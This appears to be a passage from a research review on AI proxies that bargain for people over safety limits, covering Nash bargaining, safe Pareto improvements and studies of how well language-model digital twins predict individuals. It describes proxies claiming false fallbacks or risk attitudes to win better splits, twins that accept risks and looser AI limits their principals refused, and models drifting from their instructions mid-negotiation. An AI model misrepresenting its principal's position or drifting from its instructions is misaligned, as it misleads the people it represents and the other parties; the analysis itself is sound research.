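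This is dangerous if both sides do it. Schelling imagines two parties who bargain by letter, each bound by a final offer from the moment they sign it. If both sign before either letter arrives, they are stuck with incompatible positions. The Center on Long-Term Risk, which researches conflict between AI systems, describes a similar case in which two AIs each lock a successor into demanding 60 per cent of something before either can verify what the other has done.

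### Feeding the solver a false fallback

If the factories get x, the hospitals get 1 − x and both get 0 without a deal, honest proxies settle on a limit of x = 0.5. If the hospitals appoint a proxy that acts as if they would get 0.2 without a deal, the solver maximises x(1 − x − 0.2), and x falls to 0.4. The hospitals' true payoff rises from 0.5 to 0.6. If the factories do the same, the solver maximises (x − 0.2)(0.8 − x), x returns to 0.5, and neither side gains. If both proxies accept no less than 0.6, they need 1.2 in total but only 1 is available, so there is no deal and both principals get 0.

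More generally, if the factories' proxy claims a fallback of *a* and the hospitals' proxy claims *b*, the agreed limit is

x = (1 + a − b) / 2

as long as the two claims add up to no more than 1. Each extra 0.1 that a side claims brings it another 0.05, until the total reaches 1 and any further increase destroys the deal. Each side therefore does best to claim whatever the other has left over. Claims of 0.5 and 0.5 are stable, but so are 0.9 and 0.1. Nash devised his formula to pick out one split, and once principals can choose their claims, they are back to arguing about who gives way.

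A solver also makes the tactic easier than it was for the house buyer, who had to convince the seller that he couldn't move. The solver responds to whatever number it receives, so the other side needn't know about the claim or believe it.

Principals can also misstate their attitude to risk. *Essays on Bargaining and Delegation* (Segendorff, 1998) summarises a 1979 result by Crawford and Varian. Under Nash's rule, if parties may claim any attitude from neutrality to extreme caution, each does best to claim neutrality, whatever the other does. This is bad for a safety specification. If both sides value the moderate specification at 0.6, proxies that feign neutrality might report only 0.5, and the solver would then rank it no higher than a coin toss between the loose specification and the strict one.

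### Who decides after a breakdown

In Segendorff's model, two nations each have a principal who appoints a citizen to bargain over a public good, such as cutting carbon emissions. The agreement is the Nash bargaining solution for the two agents. In one version, the principals decide what their nations contribute if the talks fail. Both principals then do better than they would without negotiation, but at least one does worse than if both had bargained in person. They appoint agents anyway, because bargaining in person is never the best choice for both at once.

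In the other version, the agents decide what their nations contribute if talks break down, and the results are worse. Each principal gains by appointing an agent who cares less about the public good than she does, because that agent would contribute little after a breakdown, which weakens the other side's position. When both principals do this, the agreement provides less of the public good than it would have if they had negotiated themselves, and both can end up worse off than if there had been no negotiation.

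Segendorff proves this for one form of preferences, but the mechanism fits a shared power grid well, because spare capacity protects everyone. Suppose two regions' proxies bargained over how much capacity each region must keep in reserve, and also ran the regions' power stations if the talks failed. Each region would want a proxy that cared little about blackouts. This is a good argument for a narrow mandate, under which a proxy may negotiate but somebody else decides what happens if the talks fail.

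A principal can make a human delegate bargain harder by changing how the delegate is paid. *Strategic delegation in Nash bargaining* (Kirstein, 2024) finds that the best contract gives the delegate a small share of any deal and a large reward if there is no deal, regardless of the delegate's bargaining skill. A developer could get the same effect without paying a reward by writing a high no-deal payoff into a proxy's training objective.

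### The choice of agent as a game

In *Agentic AI Design Should be Mediated to Promote Social Welfare* (2026), Madmon and Tennenholtz treat the choice of agents as a game that principals play before the agents meet. Each principal picks an agent, including its underlying model, prompt, tools and training. Principal i's payoff, uᵢ(a₁, …, aₙ), is her expected return after costs when all the chosen agents interact. They look for Nash equilibria, which are combinations of agents in which no principal could do better by changing only her own.

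In one example, two principals send agents to bargain over a contract. Each can use an expensive model or a cheap one, and the second can add a market-price tool, which makes the contract slightly more valuable but also shifts bargaining power towards the second principal. Whatever the other side does, the first principal does best with the cheap model, and the second does best with the cheap model plus the tool. With those choices, each gets 3.90. If both had used expensive models without the tool, the first would have got 3.91 and the second 4.23.

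Madmon and Tennenholtz want a mediator to intervene at this stage. If a platform banned the tool, both principals would still choose cheap models and would get 4.62 and 3.85. The total would rise from 7.80 to 8.47, though the second principal would lose a little. A mediator can also promise payments. In another example, two principals need a common message format but prefer different ones. The mediator promises each of them a bonus if they use the first principal's preferred format and the other doesn't. Both then choose that format, so the mediator never has to pay.

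The most realistic case uses data on 13 language models that had bargained with one another by alternating offers. Without a mediator, in equilibrium, one principal chooses Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the other chooses Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Limiting both to Google's Gemini models other than Gemini 1.5 Flash raises the sum of their payoffs by about 11 per cent. If the mediator recommends pairs of models and gives vouchers when both principals comply, the sum rises by about 30 per cent, or about 20 per cent after subtracting the cost of the vouchers.

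Madmon and Tennenholtz calculated these gains from average payoffs, so the gains don't show how real principals would respond to a mediator. They also depend on exactly which models the mediator permits. If Gemini 1.5 Flash stays on the list, a second equilibrium appears that is worse than having no restriction. A mediator would have to know the payoffs for every pair of models, and those payoffs change with each release. The models in these equilibria date from 2024 and early 2025. In bargaining over a safety specification, the mediator might be the company hosting the talks, which would then choose the agents that negotiate limits on its own product.

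Mediation may leave some principals worse off, as the ban on the tool shows. Madmon and Tennenholtz suggest that a mediator could be required to leave everyone at least as well off as they would be without mediation.

### Safe Pareto improvements

*Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2022) proposes a way to meet a strict version of that requirement. In a safe Pareto improvement, the principals change how their delegates bargain so that no principal can do worse than they would have without the change, however the delegates would have bargained. The principals needn't agree on what is fair or predict who would have won.

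Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, give an example based on Chicken, a game in which each side insists or yields and both suffer badly if both insist. In their version, the second side can also concede everything, which gives the first side 8 and the second 0. The second side would never choose this, because yielding is always better for it. But 8 is the largest combined payoff available, so the principals sign a contract to make use of it. Their delegates choose "insist" or "yield" only as tokens, and the contract turns each pair of tokens into real actions and payments.

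| Delegates' choices | Payoffs without the contract | Payoffs with the contract |
|---|---|---|
| Both insist | −9, −9 | −2, −2 |
| First insists, second yields | 5, 1 | 5, 3 |
| First yields, second insists | 1, 5 | 3, 5 |
| Both yield | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |

For instance, if the first side insists and the second yields, the second concedes everything and the first transfers 3 of its 8 to the second. Every payoff under the contract is half the old one plus 2.5, so the delegates rank their options the same way as before, and each result is at least as good for both sides.

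The argument assumes that delegates never choose an option that is worse for them than another option whatever the other side does, and that they play the same way in any two games that differ only in the scale of each side's payoffs. A learned proxy might violate the second assumption. If it has learned its principal's fear of disaster, it could insist more often when the worst payoff is −2 than when it is −9.

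Payments are also awkward in a bargain over safety, because they favour whoever can afford them. The Center on Long-Term Risk describes improvements that change only what happens after talks fail. Suppose the two grid proxies both insist on 0.6. The hospitals and factories could agree beforehand to repair the old control room together if the talks fail. Each would then get 0.3 instead of 0. If the proxies still demand what they would have demanded anyway, nobody can lose from this agreement.

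However, making a breakdown less harmful also makes it less risky to choose a tough proxy. The hospitals won't want to sign if they expect the factories to respond with a proxy that demands 0.7. To rule this out, each principal would have to choose her proxy as if the agreement didn't exist, and it is hard to see how anyone could check that. In bargains with more parties, those that stay out of the agreement may press harder on those that have signed.

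*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) proves that under certain conditions each party would prefer to take part. In the Center's summary, the conditions are that the parties commit independently, can verify how each other's programs would have responded to different commitments, and don't expect those who opt out to bargain harder against them. The Center wants to relax or better understand all three.

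The parties must also agree on which improvement to adopt. The factories might prefer a repair plan worth 0.4 to them and 0.2 to the hospitals, and the two sides would have to settle that choice before the original bargaining could start. In tests on random two-player games, Sauerberg and Oesterheld found that allowing payments made safe improvements much more common but tended to make it harder to agree on one. The Center expects advanced AIs to use such improvements by default, but it worries that hasty commitments could rule them out first. It has found that current models are mostly poor at reasoning about them.

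### Audited training and open inspection

A more direct remedy would be to have one public body train every proxy by the same audited procedure. Principals could no longer order a tougher model, and errors that affected everyone alike might cancel out. But principals would still supply the training data. A hospital that wanted its proxy to overstate its fallback could answer every question as though its generators worked, and an audit of the training procedure would not detect this.

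Fallbacks are partly a matter of fact, however, and Schelling notes that it is easier to prove something true than something false. The organisers could therefore measure what each side would have if bargaining failed, for example by having an engineer test a generator, and give the solver those figures instead of relying on what principals say. People could still exaggerate their preferences, because no test can measure how much a patient fears a three-day blackout.

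The audit would take away some of the principals' privacy. Auditors would see medical details, business costs and a list of hospitals without backup power, which an attacker could use. The audit would also weaken some principals' bargaining positions. When the hospitals' generators were worn out, accurate fallbacks of 0 for the hospitals and 4 for the factories gave the hospitals 3 points and the factories 7. A proxy that bluffed a fallback of 4 for the hospitals would have brought the split back to 5 each. Honest proxies can't bluff, so the weaker side has good reason to refuse them unless the bargaining rule also changes.

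If principals can inspect each other's proxies, they can see what a proxy will do, but not whether its claimed fallback of 0.2 is true. Inspection also makes it easier to use Schelling's tactic, which works only if the other side can see the commitment. If the hospitals can show the factories a proxy that cannot accept less than 0.6, the factories do best to settle for 0.4. This favors whichever side commits and publishes first. If both sides publish at the same time, neither has a head start, but both may have committed to 0.6, in which case they cannot agree.

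Inspection could still help if proxies can make conditional commitments, such as dropping an inflated claim once the other side's proxy verifiably does the same. But each side would need to know how the other's proxy would behave in situations that may never arise, which is hard to establish for a neural network. The obvious test is to make the proxy increasingly generous offers until it accepts one, but this reveals the least its principal would take, and the tester can then offer only that much.

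Schelling describes a mediator who compares two offers and announces only whether they are compatible, a job he thought a computing machine could do. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025) develops safe Pareto improvements from commitments that others can verify afterwards, so the parties could check each other's actions without reading each other's proxies. Either method could keep a principal's bottom line private, even if she made it up.

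## Experiments on how well models predict individuals

A principal who wants an honest proxy needs a developer who can build a model that answers as she would. Researchers have tested such models on survey questions, political statements, games played for money and group discussions. None of these tests involves a safety specification, so they show how well a model can predict someone on fairly familiar subjects. They also use different scores, and a proxy can do well on one and badly on another:

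- Choice accuracy is how often a proxy gives the same answer as its principal. For answers on a scale, it is how close the proxy comes on average.
- Correlation usually shows whether differences between proxies match differences between people. If it is high, the residents who worry most about blackouts have the proxies that report the most worry, even if every proxy reports too little.
- Outcome equivalence is whether a process ends with the same result when a proxy takes its principal's place. This is the payoff standard from the theory of faithful proxies.

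### Replacing people in a group discussion

Jarrett and colleagues tested outcome equivalence with records of 1,662 discussions among 2,290 people in the United Kingdom. Each group of three to five people considered a divisive political question, such as whether to adopt a universal basic income. Each member wrote an opinion, and an AI mediator drafted a statement meant to win the whole group's approval. The members then wrote critiques of the draft, and the mediator revised it. Participants never saw one another's opinions or critiques.

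The proxies wrote only the critiques. Jarrett and colleagues fine-tuned (further trained) two versions of DeepMind's language model Chinchilla, with 1 billion and 30 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network), on critiques by 1,828 participants. They then tested the models on 462 other people. For each person, the proxy received the question, the person's own opinion, the draft and sometimes more information about the person. It then applied what it had learned from the first group about how people in general get from an opinion to a critique.

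In a debate about a wealth tax, one participant supported a mandatory tax but warned that a severe one would drive wealthy people abroad. The fine-tuned 30-billion-parameter model kept the warning. The fine-tuned 1-billion-parameter model produced only agreement with the draft and praise for its nuance, so in a negotiation it would have dropped the participant's one condition.

Jarrett and colleagues measured the proxies' effect on outcomes by having the mediator revise each draft twice, once with the real critiques and once with critiques from proxies. A separate model estimated how much each participant would agree with each revision. Proxies without fine-tuning lowered this estimate significantly. Fine-tuned proxies lowered it little or not at all, whether they replaced one member or the whole group. PaLM 2, a larger Google model, also compared the revised statements. When proxies replaced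 one member, even the weakest model, the 1-billion version without fine-tuning, scored only 13 per cent below the best possible score. When proxies replaced everyone, the weakest model scored 30 per cent below it, and the fine-tuned 30-billion model did notably better than the rest.

The small effect of replacing one member is weak evidence that the proxies were good. Jarrett and colleagues think the effect is probably small because of the mediator, which they saw disregard outlying critiques. Suppose four people are content with a draft that allows eight-hour outages, and the fifth depends on a dialysis machine at home. If her proxy fails to object, the result is the same, because the mediator would have disregarded her objection. The proxy would pass the test without representing her, and nobody could tell from the result that the process disregarded her view. Under Nash's rule, the same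 omission could change the outcome greatly.

The experiment was also a much weaker test than the definition of fidelity it was based on. That definition takes the worst case over many mechanisms, but the experiment used one mediator and averaged the results, and no participant judged the outcomes. Each proxy also started from an opinion its principal had just written on the question being discussed, which a proxy in a real bargain would often lack.

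In *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task*, Shao (2026) used language-model agents to replay 100 human group discussions of the Wason puzzle, in which people decide which cards to turn over to test a logical rule. Shao gave each agent one participant's answer from before the discussion. The agent groups reached full consensus more often than the human groups, by about 34 percentage points for models in chat mode and 44 in reasoning mode. About a fifth of the people never posted anything, whereas the agents almost always did, but the gap in consensus was nearly the same after Shao matched the groups for participation.

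The agents therefore started from the same positions as their principals but ended at different ones. The gap may be a different size for a blackout limit, which has no correct answer, than for a logic puzzle, which does. But if proxies in a safety bargain were as agreeable as these agents, they would sign specifications that their principals would have kept arguing about. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026) compares simulated debates with a real deliberative poll and reports that matching a population's opinions and changing those opinions through discussion are distinct properties. Leike's proposal to simulate citizens' deliberations would need a model that gets both right.

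### Agents built from interviews

*Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known attempt to model specific individuals. An AI interviewer spent about two hours asking each of 1,052 Americans about their lives and their views on society. Park and colleagues then created an agent for each person by putting the whole transcript into a language model's prompt and telling the model to imitate that person. The participants and their agents answered 177 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running American study of attitudes and circumstances. They also took a personality test, played five economic games and took part in five experiments. The participants repeated these tasks two weeks later.

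Park and colleagues used the second round to measure how often people repeated their own answers, since an agent can hardly be expected to predict an answer that the person herself doesn't repeat. The agents matched 68.85 per cent of people's survey answers, while people matched 81.25 per cent of their own in the second round. Dividing the first figure by the second gives the widely quoted result that the agents were 85 per cent as accurate as the participants themselves. Agents that knew only a person's age, gender, race and politics reached 71 per cent on this scale, so the interviews clearly helped.

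The scale makes every agent look better than it is, however, because most people answer many survey questions the same way. In a later version of the study, always giving the most common answer matched about 59 per cent of responses, and people matched about 80 per cent of their own. A proxy that knew nothing about its principal would therefore have scored about 75 per cent on the scale.

### Digital twins

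A digital twin here is a language model given a large file of one person's answers. Toubia, Gui and colleagues (2025) published answers from 2,058 Americans to 500 questions on personality, reasoning, money and other topics in *Twin-2K-500*. Each person spent about two and a half hours answering. The researchers held back the answers to some classic experiments on judgement and a pricing study, and asked the twins to predict them. The twins scored 71.7 per cent, against 81.7 per cent for people answering the same questions again and 59.2 per cent for random guesses. The twins' accuracy was 88 per cent of people's own consistency, but covered only 56 per cent of the gap between guessing and that consistency. Accuracy varied little across more than a dozen combinations of model, format and prompt.

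Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, gave the same twins a much harder test. They invited the original participants back for 19 new studies with 164 outcomes, such as how willing people were to share an article or apply for a job. The hundreds of personal answers behind each twin added almost nothing to average accuracy. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the twins scored 0.748, compared with 0.746 for the same language model given only 14 demographic facts about the person and 0.734 for the model given no personal information.

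The correlation improved more, from 0.145 with demographics alone to about 0.20 with the full file, but 0.20 accounts for only about 4 per cent of the variation between people. Peng and colleagues use a small example to show how correlation can improve while accuracy doesn't. Two people with similar demographics rate their lack of control over their lives at 2 and 4 out of 7. If their digital twins both answer 3, each is wrong by one point. If the twins answer 3 and 5, each is still wrong by one point, but their answers correctly show which person feels less in control.

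The twins' answers also varied less than people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes. On average, they were closer to the answers of the model given no information about the person than to those of the people they represented. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026), which tests predictions of personality, likewise warns that a low average error can come from staying close to the population average. A proxy that does this will fit unusual people badly, even though it fits typical people well.

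This matters in a bargain because the parties are there to settle their differences. Suppose again that a limit x is worth x to the factories and 1 − x to the hospitals, and that both get 0 without a deal. If most people in the training data share the factories' preferences, the hospitals' proxy might learn to give those preferences a quarter of the weight, so that it values the limit at 0.75(1 − x) + 0.25x. The solver then maximises x(0.75 − 0.5x), and the limit moves from 0.5 to 0.75. The hospitals get 0.25, half of what an accurate proxy would have got them. If both proxies had moved equally far towards each other, the limit would have stayed at 0.5.

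Peng and colleagues found that twins were more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes, moderate politics and moderate religious attendance. A poor patient with strong views would probably get a less accurate proxy than a factory manager would.

Some errors also went in the same direction for nearly everyone. Compared with their principals, the twins were more trusting of other people and more accepting of algorithms in hiring, and they tended to treat technology as a safe tool under human control. If proxies with these biases bargained over an AI controller, they might all accept looser limits than their principals would. As in virtual democracy, adding more principals would not average out an error that all the proxies share.

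### What newer models have changed

Park and colleagues have since rerun their study with Claude Opus 5.5, a current model from Anthropic, using people's survey answers as well as their interviews. They left out duplicates of the test questions. The new results overtake their 2024 figures and appear in the table with those from the two studies of digital twins. For the economic games, accuracy is 100 per cent minus the average error. The tests differ too much to allow comparison between rows, but each row shows how much a proxy gained from information about its principal.

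| Test | Proxy | Same person, asked again | No information about the person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toubia and colleagues: classic experiments and prices | 72% | 82% | 59% (random answers) |
| Peng and colleagues: 19 new studies | 75% | – | 73% (same model, empty file) |
| Park and colleagues, rerun: General Social Survey | 73% | 80% | 59% (most common answer) |
| Park and colleagues, rerun: economic games | 71% | 79% | 72% (average choice) |

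On the social survey, the new agents close about two thirds of the gap between the accuracy of always guessing the most common answer and the rate at which people repeat their own answers. They agree with their principals 73 per cent of the time and with a generic simulation 64 per cent of the time, whereas one of the main complaints about digital twins has been that they resemble the generic simulation more. Their answers vary 87 per cent as much as people's do. Their accuracy differs by less than three percentage points across education and income groups, no more than those groups differ in how consistently they repeat their own answers. Park and colleagues also fine-tuned an open model, Qwen3.5-27B, on participants' responses, and it did slightly better, at about 75 per cent.

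These gains may not extend to unfamiliar questions. Peng and colleagues designed new studies because well-known surveys and experiments may be in a language model's training data. On these new studies, neither GPT-5 nor Gemini 3 Pro beat the older GPT-4.1, whose best correlation was 0.23. Newer models have since been released and may do better, but a higher score on the General Social Survey doesn't show that they do.

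The economic games are closer to bargaining, because they test what people do when generosity or trust can cost them money. In the dictator game, for example, one player decides how much of a sum to give to another. In these games, the proxies given interviews and surveys did no better than proxies given only demographics, or than a forecast that everyone would make the average choice. Their choices were also closer than people's to the ones that earn the most money. Park and colleagues suggest that interviews may reveal the values people express without showing how they act when money or reputation is at stake.

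The fine-tuned Qwen model gave nearly everyone the same answer, which made its error in the games smaller than that of any prompted agent. It would look like the best proxy for a negotiator if judged by average error alone, although its answers barely distinguished one principal from another.

*When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (Wang, Hunt and colleagues, 2026) separates these two abilities by testing whether a twin can predict who will be above or below the average of people facing the same question. Only this ability makes the twin a model of one person. In 12 comparisons with the original Twin-2K-500 predictions, the median correlation on this test was 0.028. Wang and colleagues then tried six models, including GPT-5.4, on a study of how Democrats and Republicans think the other party sees them. The researchers expected this to be easier because knowing someone's party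 should help. Newer models and fuller profiles improved some scores, but not reliably enough to replace human answers.

Models predict whole groups better than individuals. *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) compares a small specialised system with Claude Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 on opinion surveys. For each of the three, moving about 6 per cent of the predicted answers to other options would have made the distribution match the real one. This would be useful if the principal were a country or a patients' association. But errors about individuals can cancel out in a total, which is why *AI Alignment for Digital Democracy* (2026) scores simulated voters one by one as well as by group result. A distribution of opinions is also not enough to determine a group's bargaining position. If 30 per cent of an association would accept a loose limit and 70 per cent would not,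 somebody still has to decide what the association as a whole would give up to avoid the loose limit.

### Predicting what people think of a proposal

A bargaining proxy has to judge proposals its principal has never seen. *Generative Social Choice* (Fish et al., 2023) describes a system that depends on this ability. The system produces a short list of statements meant to represent a population's views in proportion, so if there are five statements, each represents a fifth of the people. One part of the system writes candidate statements, and another predicts how each person would rate them.

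In a pilot in August 2024, 100 Americans wrote at length about abortion and rated five statements by how well each captured their view. GPT-4o predicted each person's fifth rating from their written answers, their other four ratings and their explanations. Its average error was 0.93 points on a seven-point scale. When Fish and colleagues compared pairs of actual ratings that differed, the model put them in the right order 86.7 per cent of the time. The figure was 87.4 per cent when both ratings came from the same person, so the model's accuracy did not come only from identifying popular statements or generous raters.

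That last figure comes closest of all the scores in these studies to what a bargaining solver needs, because it shows whether a proxy can predict which of two options its principal prefers. It still covers only the order of the options, which is enough for the method Fish and colleagues use but not for Nash's. The conditions were also favourable, since everyone had just spent about 26 minutes writing about the one subject on which the model had to predict them.

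*Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) gives a lower figure for choices between policies. Six older models predicted which of two proposals a participant would choose, with the proposals taken from the programmes of Lula and Bolsonaro, rivals for the Brazilian presidency. When both proposals came from the same candidate, so that party loyalty gave no clue, the models were right 65 to 77 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for random guessing. People negotiating a blackout limit would often face similar choices, between two versions of a plan that nobody has yet labelled as left or right.

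Fish and colleagues then showed their finished list to 100 new people and matched 20 of them to each statement. On average, these people rated their statement 5.31 out of 6, and all but one felt at least well represented. A list that GPT-4o wrote in a single step, without any individual predictions, scored 5.15. The high rating shows that the list suited the population, but not that each proxy represented its own principal, because the original 100 participants never rated the list.

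GPT-4o was also poor at finding groups of people who could agree on a statement, and the follow-up paper, *Generative Social Choice: The Next Generation* (2025), reports the same problem. Both systems use a conventional clustering algorithm for that step. For important decisions, Fish and colleagues recommend a final vote in which participants could reject the list if a large enough group preferred a statement it had left out. This form of ratification would catch some errors that the accuracy scores miss.

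### Rare and serious risks

One question in the Twin-2K-500 data resembles a choice about a safety specification. It describes a flu that kills 10 per cent of the people who catch it, and a vaccine that prevents the flu but kills 5 per cent of the people who take it. About 45 per cent of participants refused the vaccine, but only 4 per cent of their digital twins did. At least 41 per cent of participants therefore had a twin that accepted a risk of death they had refused, although the twins' average accuracy over all the tasks was 72 per cent.

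Many people think it is worse to cause a death than to fail to prevent one, so they may not accept that the twins were right just because 5 per cent is less than 10. Dalrymple's harm criterion for ARIA in effect reflects the same view, and proxies like these twins would be unlikely to insist on that criterion. A proxy that corrects its principal's reasoning may sometimes help her, but it no longer reproduces her choices faithfully.

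The twins also all chose alike in the Allais problem, which offers a choice between a safer, smaller prize and a riskier, larger one. Every twin took the safer option, while people were split. The twins' choices would therefore have given a bargaining solver no information about how their principals' attitudes to risk differed. In another experiment, people were more willing to gamble when the same outcomes were presented as losses. The twins reproduced this effect on average, slightly overstating it, but Wang and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.003 between the twins and their principals after removing the average effect. These proxies would have passed a check of averages but been useless for telling a cautious patient from a bold one. All the twins ran on GPT-4.1-mini, and a newer model might do better.

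A good average can hide failures like these because serious risks make up a small part of any general test. Suppose ten questions in a test of 1,000 concern disasters. One proxy gets 80 per cent of the ordinary questions right but every disaster question wrong, while another gets 79 per cent of the ordinary questions right and every disaster question right. Both would score 79.2 per cent, but only the second should be considered for use in a safety specification.

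A more suitable test would start from the principals' own choices between whole control policies. Developers would train the proxies on some of these choices and hold out the rest. They would then run the bargaining solver twice, once with utilities from the held-out choices and once with utilities from the proxies' predictions, and compare what each principal got. They would need to report both the average and the worst results, particularly for small groups. None of the experiments here did this, and where very small probabilities are involved, even the principals' own choices would be an unreliable standard.

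More personal data may not fill the gap. Park and colleagues estimate that interviewees stated the answer to about 10% of the survey questions and gave some basis for inferring the answer to another 40%. For the remaining half, the model had to rely on general information about people. A two-hour conversation about somebody's life will probably contain even less about a three-day blackout. Proxies built on the same language model could all give that model's guess on the subject, so the solver would have little disagreement to settle even if the principals disagreed strongly.

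## Repeated measurements of how proxy and principal drift apart

The accuracy scores in these experiments describe a proxy at a single moment. A blackout limit could stay in force for years, and a proxy that matched its principal when the developer trained it may no longer match her when the limit comes up for revision. A gap between them can have four causes:

- The principal changes. A resident who used to tolerate short outages starts dialysis at home.
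- Her answers were never stable, so the proxy learned what she happened to say on one day.
- The AI model changes, because the developer installs a new version or because the proxy wanders from its instructions during a long negotiation.
- The world model gains a concept that nobody has asked her about.

Unstable answers aren't strictly drift, because the gap between proxy and principal exists from the start. But the gap is visible only when somebody repeats the question, and then it looks just like a change of mind.

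### The same dilemma on different days

Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, asked people which of two patients should get the only available kidney. The patients differed in, for example, how many years of life they would gain and how many dependents they had. Participants judged 60 pairs per session in up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six pairs appeared in every session, in a different order to make them harder to recognise. The samples were small, with 19 people in the first study and 52 in the second.

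On pairs where nearly everyone agreed, people almost never changed their answer. On the four pairs that divided participants most, they went against their own usual choice 10 to 14 per cent of the time (the paper's summary gives 10 to 18 per cent). Haste doesn't seem to explain this, because in the second study these answers took longer than the usual ones. People changed their answers most often when they seemed to give the two patients nearly equal priority.

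Boerstler and colleagues then fitted a separate model to each person's answers from each session and compared the models' predictions for every possible pair of patients. Two models of the same person from different days agreed about 80 per cent of the time, only slightly more often than models of two different people, which agreed 73 to 75 per cent of the time. Some disagreement was inevitable with only 60 answers per model, and even an artificial participant who always followed one rule produced models that agreed only 88 or 89 per cent of the time. The comparison between people also makes them look somewhat less consistent than they are, because the models of different people used answers from all their sessions and so contained less random error. ARIA cited the study in its 2024 call when listing the limitations that tools for deliberating about safety specifications should overcome.

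*Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025) found similar instability in a larger study. The 404 people analysed, who had each completed at least three of five sessions, changed their answers to repeated pairs 6 to 20 per cent of the time. A person's fitted models agreed less when the sessions were further apart, though the correlation was weak (−0.12).

The instability made participants harder to predict. Neural networks trained on one person's choices had an error rate 16 percentage points higher for people whose answers and fitted models were both unstable than for people who were stable in both. In three of four comparisons, errors for the unstable group also became more common as more questions separated the training data from the test. This is the closest thing to a measured rate of drift, but it covers days rather than years, and the participants were laypeople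 with nothing at stake.

Choices alone don't show why someone began choosing differently. Many of the more stable participants gradually relied on fewer features of the patients. Keswani and colleagues point out that these participants may have been tired, in which case a proxy should follow their earlier answers, or may have worked out what mattered to them, in which case it should follow the later ones.

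### Attitudes to risk

Nash bargaining depends on attitudes to risk, and people's reports of those attitudes are unstable too. *Same Person, Different Advice* (Bakshi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) used an American survey that asked 3,712 people how much financial risk they would take, then asked them again two years later. The second time, 41 per cent chose a different answer from the four available. The 2008 financial crisis fell between the two interviews, so some people's attitudes probably did change, although the average answer barely moved. In another study, with a six-month gap and no crisis, 36 per cent of 171 people changed their answers by at least two points on a scale from 0 to 10.

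The method of asking also matters. Bagaïni, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *A systematic review and meta-analyses of the temporal stability and convergent validity*, pooled 358 measures of people's attitudes to risk and found that stability varied widely with the kind of measure, the area of life and the person's age. Questions about gambles don't guarantee reliable answers. Bakshi and colleagues cite an estimate that random error accounts for more of the variation in answers about hypothetical gambles with income than people's real attitudes do.

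Small variation in the manager's answers can change a blackout limit considerably. In the earlier example, a proxy that learned (1 − x)ᵏ for the hospitals produced a limit of 1/(1 + k). If those answers imply k = 1 on Monday and k = 0.5 on Thursday, the limit moves from 0.5 to 0.67.

This kind of noise carries over into language models' recommendations. Bakshi and colleagues asked seven models, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, how much of a household's savings should be in stocks, varying only the answer about risk. When that answer had changed between the two interviews, the recommended share moved by 24 to 35 percentage points on average. Repeating an identical prompt moved it by at most about four points.

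Statisticians have a standard correction for noisy answers:

estimate = m + λ(x − m)

Here *x* is the person's answer, *m* is the answer expected from somebody in her circumstances, and λ is the share of the difference between them to believe. Bakshi and colleagues put λ at 0.33 for the American survey, assuming that every change was noise. A proxy that used this correction would be steadier, but it would also move every unusual principal's answer two thirds of the way towards the answer expected from people like her. When they merely told the models that the answers were unreliable, the models recommended that people who had refused to take any risk put 22 per cent in stocks, instead of 4 per cent. If a patient's fear of blackouts is real, a correction like this takes away part of her bargaining position.

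### Questions chosen by software

Developers can shorten a questionnaire with active learning, in which software uses a person's earlier answers to choose the most informative next question. The software usually picks questions where the person values the options almost equally, and Boerstler's participants wavered most on such questions.

Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2024), in *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation*, tested active learning on simulated people who answered up to 50 questions. When the options had five features and a person's preferences changed partway through, the better of two active-learning methods usually recovered and soon did better than random questions. With ten features and a late or drastic change, both methods often did no better than random questions, and sometimes did worse, because they kept relying on answers that no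 longer applied.

The better method kept its advantage when people made random mistakes on close calls, but mostly lost it when the importance they gave to each feature varied from one question to the next. The fitted models from different sessions suggest that some real people's priorities vary in this way. Before using the shortcut, a developer would have to repeat questions to measure how stable a principal's priorities are, which would use up some of the time saved.

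### Forty principals over a year

Even rare changes of mind add up when there are many principals. Suppose 40 principals bargain over one clause about outages, and each has a 5 per cent chance of changing position on it within a year, independently of the others. The chance that nobody changes position is 0.95⁴⁰, or about 13 per cent, so the chance that at least one proxy is out of date after a year is about 87 per cent. To keep that chance below 10 per cent, the organisers would have to ask everyone again about every 19 days.

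One outdated proxy may hardly change the outcome. If 20 principals share the factories' preferences and 20 share the hospitals', the Nash solution sets the limit at 0.5. If one principal has moved from the hospitals' side to the factories' side but her proxy hasn't been updated, the limit stays at 0.5 when it should be 0.525. But if her fallback has changed instead, the deal may now be worse for her than no deal, which Nash's rule doesn't allow for any party.

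Assuming that people change their minds independently of one another is also optimistic, because many would change their minds in the same week after a three-day blackout. If changes cluster like this, every proxy would be up to date in most years, but in a bad year most of the proxies would be wrong in the same direction.

### Changes in the AI model

A new version of a language model can give different answers on behalf of the same person. *Should you use LLMs to simulate opinions?* (2025) reports that successive versions of one model produced different simulated opinions from the same prompt. Without new answers from people, nobody could tell whether public opinion had also changed. *Probable but Not Valid* (2026) adds that such changes may happen without notice and that studies of simulated survey respondents usually test one version of each model. Good results for one version are therefore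 weak evidence about the next.

Freezing the model version removes this source of drift for as long as the provider keeps that version available. It also gives up improvements, which can be large, as Park's rerun with a newer model showed.

Negotiating agents can also drift within a single conversation. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) summarises earlier experiments, including one in which models departed significantly from their instructions within eight rounds. One suggested cause is that the original instructions carry less weight as the conversation grows, and researchers have also seen models revert to their default behaviour. If a proxy's knowledge of its principal is a file in its prompt, that file could lose influence during a long negotiation, and the proxy would then represent her less faithfully. The solver design avoids this problem because its proxies only supply utilities.

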